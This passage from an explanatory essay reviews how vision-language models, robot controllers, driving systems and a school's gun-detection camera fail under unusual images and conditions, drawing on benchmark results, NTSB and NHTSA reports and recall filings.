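Every model did worse than guessing on the original photographs. GPT-4o's score means little, because the set consists of questions it had already got wrong. The other models must share many of GPT-4o's errors, because otherwise they would have done about as well on these photographs as on ordinary questions. They may share some of those errors because the questions are hard.

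The generated pictures are a fairer test for o3 and o4-mini, which were not used to choose the questions. Both models were right about half the time, compared with more than 80% on ordinary questions. All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark does not measure how often such cues occur in everyday use, because the researchers started with errors.

A warning in the prompt helped more here than it did with the extra legs. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16% to 42%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, reached 52%. Neither is far above the 41% expected from guessing.

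Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained two small models on most of the cues and tested them on photographs with cues left out of training.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Unseen cues, Llama | Unseen cues, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs with a misleading cue | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
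| Generated pictures with a misleading cue | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, and suggest that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts there too. But the models could instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer, since it is wrong in every misleading picture. That would help with unseen cues and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing ordinary questions into the training gives models no reward for following this rule, and the mixed training still gained about 30 points on unseen cues, so the models probably did learn something useful. Each test set had only about 25 original photographs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

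### Familiar objects that are hard to notice

Objects can also be difficult to recognize because they matter little to the scene. For *OODBench* (2026), Lin, Bai and colleagues took everyday photographs and street scenes in which people had already labelled the objects. They used CLIP and BLIP-2, another network that matches pictures with text, to find labels that fitted their picture poorly. They called an object "simple" if only one network flagged it and "hard" if both did. The resulting test has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a given kind of object.

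GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on ordinary objects, 73% on the simple set and 65% on the hard set, where guessing would get 50%. An unspecified version of Gemini fell from 91% to 64%. Eight open models from the same period also did much worse on the hard set.

The results don't establish that these objects are out-of-distribution for the models, as Lin and colleagues describe them. An object may score poorly because it looks unusual, or because it is so small or hidden that the picture may not contain enough information. Choosing objects that confuse CLIP also puts models with CLIP-like encoders at a disadvantage, much as ImageNet-A disadvantaged networks similar to ResNet-50. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring networks changed the tested models' accuracy by only about two points, but those networks also learned by matching pictures with text.

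The benchmark shows how quickly errors build up when a question takes several steps. Lin and colleagues asked models whether an object was present, then how many there were, and then whether there were more of one object than another. A model got credit for the third step only if its counts were also right.

| | Object present | Correct count | Correct count and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary objects | 94.8% | 48.3% | 30.8% |
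| GPT-4o, hard objects | 76.4% | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemini, ordinary objects | 91.4% | 58.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemini, hard objects | 72.3% | 42.8% | 27.9% |

Counting even ordinary objects was difficult. GPT-4o's accuracy fell far more when the task changed from recognition to counting than when the objects changed from ordinary to hard.

### Longer reasoning

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which could help them notice that a picture contradicts an expectation. In Vo and colleagues' tests, it helped with some tasks. The three reasoning models answered correctly on 27% to 44% of the altered chessboards, compared with 9% for the other two models, but they scored less than 1% on the animals.

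As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking, but the hardest pictures may also have prompted the longest reasoning. Tools for cropping and enlarging a picture raised o4-mini's accuracy by only two percentage points, partly because the model used them on just 30% of questions.

Lin and colleagues also found mixed results when they asked models to work step by step. Gemini's accuracy on the hard objects rose from 64% to 73%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects fell from 92% to 78%.

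Irrelevant details in an image can cause a different kind of reasoning error. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took questions about charts, mathematical figures and other images, and added a true, plausible detail to each image that didn't affect the answer. People designed 100 examples, then GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote instructions for an image generator to make more. People checked every image and kept 506.

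The test included several reasoning models and the ordinary models their developers built them from, so any difference within a pair is unlikely to come from the encoder's design.

| Model | Original image | With distractor | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| MMR1, reasoning version | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka, reasoning version | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
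| R1-OneVision, reasoning version | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1, reasoning version | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker, reasoning version | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning versions lost more than the model they came from. Sun and colleagues found no such pattern for noise, blur and similar damage, where a reasoning model and its original usually failed on the same images. They also report that the models' wrong answers often cited the distractor as evidence. This suggests that the models detected the relevant information but reasoned from the wrong detail.

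The differences are modest, however. For the two Qwen3 models, 2.8 points is about 14 questions. MMR1 lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL but was still slightly more accurate with the distractors present. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about a fifth as much as the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and GPT-5 lost about half as much as the older GPT-4o, so this weakness may be shrinking.

### Blur, flips and other damage

Vision-language models may use different networks from earlier vision systems, but a blurred camera still gives them blurred images. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 49 kinds of image alteration. They applied 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven at one, for 133 settings in all. They tested no closed commercial models. Their main results are averages for the nine models that answered without extended reasoning.

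On MMBench, mild alterations lowered the score by at most one point in 304 of 378 combinations of model and alteration. Even heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by well under a point. These models are much less sensitive to common damage than the ImageNet networks of 2019 were, although the two tests used different tasks and levels of damage.

How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the models' scores. Mild "glass blur", which scrambles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while Saxena and colleagues put the loss from severe darkening at 1.6 points. The darkening figure looks too low, because their separate results for the three Qwen models show a loss of 4.0 points. Even so, mild glass blur lowered those models' scores more, by 7.0 points.

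Stronger glass blur did less harm than mild glass blur. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points, then 5.6 and 4.1 as the strength increased. The strength setting controls the amount of blur, so the stronger versions may have smoothed over some of the scrambled pixels. The researchers suspect that scrambling is harmful because the encoders process a picture in patches, and scrambling disturbs the fine structure within each patch. Enlarging and warping pictures at full strength caused losses of up to 34 points.

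Saxena and colleagues counted how often accuracy failed to fall steadily as alterations got stronger. This happened in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, but they counted any reversal, however small. On average, stronger alterations did more harm on both tests. On MMMU-Pro, the average loss was about 0.4 points for mild alterations, 0.9 for medium and 1.7 for strong. With 532 questions, half a point is fewer than three answers, so chance could easily produce many of the reversals.

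Some of the most striking losses may come from outdated answer keys rather than errors of sight. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 and mirroring the pictures lowered them by 6.9. The researchers kept the questions and correct answers the same, but mirroring a picture changes the right answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about colour. A model that read the altered picture correctly would then be marked wrong. Unfamiliar orientation probably caused some of the loss, but the score can't show how much.

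### Robots that act on what they see

Saxena and colleagues note that developers now build robot controllers directly on vision-language models, and that these robots inherit the models' weaknesses. The controller takes a camera picture and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and produces movements instead of words. Researchers usually report the share of tasks the robot completes.

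This success rate combines errors of seeing with errors of acting. A robot that drops a cup may have mistaken it for a bowl, misjudged its position, or seen everything correctly and gripped it badly. Small errors also add up over a task. If a robot gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes about 61% of its attempts. At 97% per step, it completes about 22%. A small decline in how well the robot sees can therefore cause a steep fall in its success rate, which isn't comparable with an equal fall in a classifier's accuracy.

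In LIBERO-Plus (2025), a test for robot arms, high success rates fell after modest changes to the camera's position or the robot's starting position, probably for different reasons. Turning a camera by three degrees shifts the apparent position of a cup one metre away by about five centimetres. A robot that has learned to reach for a certain place in the picture may still recognise the cup but close its gripper beside it. A test that only required the robot to name the object would not detect this visual error in locating it.

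When the arm starts somewhere else and the camera stays still, the cup looks the same as before, but reaching it takes a different movement. A robot that has practised from only one starting position may fail because it has not learned that movement. The arm usually appears in the picture too, and it now looks different, so even this test doesn't measure acting alone.

A simulator can help distinguish failures of vision from failures of movement because it records the exact position of every object. An experimenter can train one controller on these positions and another on camera images, then move the camera or the arm for both. If only the controller that uses images fails, the problem is in its vision. If both fail, the robot has probably not learned the movement. RoboStressBench (2026) separates visual failures further by testing materials, viewpoint, lighting and geometry individually.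 Developers need this detail to choose a remedy, since training on images with varied lighting would do little for a robot that reaches for the wrong place after someone has moved its camera.

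## 2016 to 2026: driving systems and security cameras

A driving system, like a robot, can fail through errors in perception or errors in action. Investigators of a crash on a public road have only recordings, software logs and information from the manufacturer to determine which kind of error caused it.

### Four places where the chain can break

A driving system collects sensor data, identifies what is around the car, estimates how reliable that result is, and chooses a movement. The table groups incidents by the step that failed.

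| Failure | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Fog, glare or a parked van hides the hazard from the sensors | A careful person cannot find the hazard in the recording |
| Misreading | The hazard is in the data, but the software misses or mislabels it | A person finds it easily, but the software's log does not contain it |
| Unnoticed blindness | The sensors can no longer see well, and the system carries on as before | The log shows no warning and no loss of confidence |
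| Wrong action | The software identifies the hazard and responds unsafely | The log contains the hazard, correctly labelled, before the car moves |

One incident can involve several of these failures. For example, fog may hide a stopped car, and the software may fail to detect the fog. Most systems also rely on a human backup, such as a driver or remote operator, who can make mistakes too.

### The white trailer and the woman with a bicycle

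On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Tesla wrote afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2017 that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise and brake for vehicles crossing the car's path. It also found that the driver had relied too heavily on the automation, with his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The NTSB emphasised these findings, although people often describe the crash as a case of a camera that failed to detect white on white. The car also had radar, which doesn't depend on the colour of a trailer.

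The bright sky may have reduced the detail the camera captured, but it is more likely that the system misread the image. Collision-avoidance systems of the time mainly recognised the backs of vehicles ahead. Five years earlier, Torralba and Efros had warned of much the same problem with pictures of cars.

The NTSB's report on the Uber crash of March 2018 is much more detailed, because Uber's test car logged what its software was doing. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph at night in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. A car braking hard from that speed needs about 30 metres to stop.

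The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her as standing still or moving along the road, although her positions over those seconds showed she was crossing it.

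The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The employee meant to supervise it had been looking at her phone. The crash therefore involved a misreading followed by a wrong action, not lost information.

Driving systems can still lose track of a person their sensors have already detected. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported an example to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a stationary Zoox car could stop detecting a person lying right beside it and then drive off. The sensors might lose information because the person is too close, or the tracking software might misread what the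 sensors captured.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Radar gives a coarser picture than a camera but works much better in fog and glare. Tesla also added a degradation detector, software meant to detect when the camera images are poor and warn the driver.

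NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026, the count had risen to nine. NHTSA's closing summary of that stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not warned the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

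A late warning is of little use at motorway speed. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, the car travels about 44 metres before the braking starts and another 60 before it stops. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver would need a warning at least three and a half seconds before the moving car would otherwise reach it.

Tesla began to develop a better degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. It later told the agency that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. NHTSA believes that these gaps could have led to under-reporting.

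On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related. In the opening summary for this stage, NHTSA expressed concern about both the original degradation detector and the updated version. The agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

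On 2 July, NHTSA followed up with a letter containing 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of using cameras alone, but the letter does not describe its contents. In another request, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

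The letter also asks how many pictures of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the detector, and how often each version was right or wrong. A trained detector can itself fail under distribution shift. If it was trained on few pictures of dust lit by a low sun, it may miss the conditions in which the driver most needs a warning.

A more sensitive detector would also give more false warnings and might make the car brake for no reason. NHTSA asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce such false detections, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards. Uber's one-second delay was also a response to false detections.

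Tesla said in April 2025 that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of visibility caused by glare. The name presumably means that the software uses the sensor's raw light measurements rather than a finished picture, in which very bright areas may have lost their detail. This could plausibly help with glare, but it could do less about thick fog or dust, which scatters light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA asked for the test results.

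Tesla requires an attentive driver in its manuals and states in small print on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. Its advertising has made bolder claims. NHTSA asked the company to account for 15 public examples, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to someone who had said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

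NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of Tesla's answers from 12 August to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the answers about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash.

NHTSA alleges that the system failed to notice when its cameras' view was impaired, and its account of the nine crashes supports this. It is unclear from the public documents whether the images also lacked the information needed to detect the vehicle ahead or the software misread usable images. NHTSA has asked for the video from each crash, which would let it check whether a person can see the vehicle ahead.

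Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a crash on 13 October 2026 about which even less is known. A Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. They had not confirmed that FSD was on, so it is not yet clear whether any part of the system failed. If the driver's account is right, both the driving system and the driver monitoring failed. Earlier in the visibility investigation, NHTSA had warned Tesla against promoting FSD to drowsy drivers.

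### Smoke, floodwater and roadworks

Zoox and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, run driverless cars that carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. More sensors reduce the risk of losing information, but both companies still had to issue recalls in 2026. For these cars, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they may drive.

| Company | Hazard | Vehicles | Remedy |
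|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Floodwater | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a permanent fix still in development in May |
| Waymo | Freeway roadworks | 3,871 | New software in all driverless cars by 29 June |
| Zoox | Heavy smoke | 105 | New software on 15 July |

The flood case is the clearest example of a wrong action. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. The car may have been unable to determine the water's depth, because the surface of muddy water does not reveal it. But it had detected the danger, and stopping would have been safer.

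In April, six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs, which makes these misreadings. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says these cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear whether they misread the scene or saw it correctly and acted wrongly. The remedy does not settle this, because the new software improves both recognition and priorities.

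The Zoox recall followed a single incident in Las Vegas on 20 June. Heavy smoke hid a fire scene that the emergency services had not yet marked off with cones. An empty Zoox car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with help from a remote employee. Nobody was injured, and Zoox reported that it had found no similar incidents.

The smoke hid the fire scene from the car, but thick smoke is itself a visible sign of danger. Zoox describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), writing that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The car may therefore have failed to recognise the smoke, or recognised it without treating it as a reason to stop. Zoox left the report's cause field blank.

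Shortly before the recall, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had told developers of driverless cars to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency services by the end of July. He cited "a clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to recognise smoke and flares, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. NHTSA does not consider emergency scenes rare edge cases. One car may rarely encounter a fire, but a fleet that drives all day in a large city will encounter emergency vehicles regularly, so developers can expect such scenes and collect examples of them.

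### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August. Its cars are programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some moved off to clear the road because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo lists 12 related police citations and no collisions. By this account, the cars had recognised that they should yield to the bus but wrongly predicted what would happen next, so the failure came after basic recognition.

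Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

Some press accounts give the wrong number for these later incidents. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, writes that the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations after the update. But the district's letter, as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, gives 19 as the total. Five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district about its software updates. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the fix.

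At least one later incident involved human error. Wilson reports that a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus, while Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) describes a January incident in which a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present. These may be two accounts of the same event. In both, the car had requested help and the remote worker gave a wrong answer. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the other incidents.

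Waymo responded to the inquiry by saying that it had improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March 2026, as quoted in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because the first known incident did not lead to a citation and few school buses run during the summer holidays.

NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Head Topics, the nine-year-old had climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic, and the Waymo was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. She had minor injuries. If the other cars hid her until the last moment, the sensors could not have detected her sooner, and the question is whether the car should have driven more slowly past places where a child might be hidden.

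### Incidents and crash rates

Judging whether these cars are more dangerous than human drivers requires comparing crashes per mile. A list of incidents is not enough, because people also drive into floodwater and pass stopped school buses. Most of the available comparisons come from companies with an interest in the result.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do. A 2024 study it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than with human drivers. Insurance claims are a useful check because Waymo does not decide which ones people file, but the study was not independent because Waymo employees helped write it.

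The safety statistics Tesla publishes for FSD measure the software and the driver together, since an attentive driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused. They therefore can't show how safe the cars would be without supervision.

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes a long time to produce reliable figures. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal accidents' worth of deaths, meaning 1.2 people killed, per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate, the chance that it drives *n* hundred million miles without a death is

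*e*^(−1.2*n*)

This falls to 5% when *n* is 2.5. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to give good evidence that its death rate is below average.

A low overall rate can also hide a serious weakness in one condition, just as average accuracy can hide a failure on one group of patients. Suppose a system drives 1% of its miles in fog, where it crashes ten times as often as a person, and crashes 80% less often than a person everywhere else. If the human rate is 1 in all conditions, the system's overall rate is

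0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.30

A driving system could have 70% fewer crashes than people overall and still be very dangerous in fog. To detect this, investigators need to know how many miles the cars drive in fog and how many crashes they have there. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility. The nine crashes NHTSA identified are good evidence of a defect in the warning system, but investigators can't calculate a crash rate from them alone.

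Crash statistics also omit some kinds of harm. For example, a self-driving car that delays an emergency vehicle can lead to a death without being in a crash. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to Head Topics.

So Waymo's cars may well crash less often than human drivers and still have failures that need fixing. The evidence for the lower crash rate would be stronger if it came from researchers without ties to the company.

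### The school alarm in Baltimore County

People may act on alarms from security cameras within minutes. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert software analysing camera footage at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a possible gun in the hands of a 16-year-old student. He had been holding an empty bag of crisps. Police officers arrived with their guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him before they found that he was unarmed.

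The model's error was a false alarm. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and found no gun, so the image probably contained enough information and the model misread it, although the staff may have seen more of the footage than that image. The student said he had been holding the bag with two hands and one finger out, which may have made it look like a gun. One case does not show how often the software makes such mistakes, but guns are so rare in schools that even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms.

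The security staff checked the image and correctly cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Omnilert acknowledged the false alarm but said its system had worked as intended, because it had passed the image to people for checking. That is a fair description of the software's role. Training the model on more pictures of people holding crisp bags might have prevented the alarm, but it would not have fixed the problem that the principal did not know about the cancellation.
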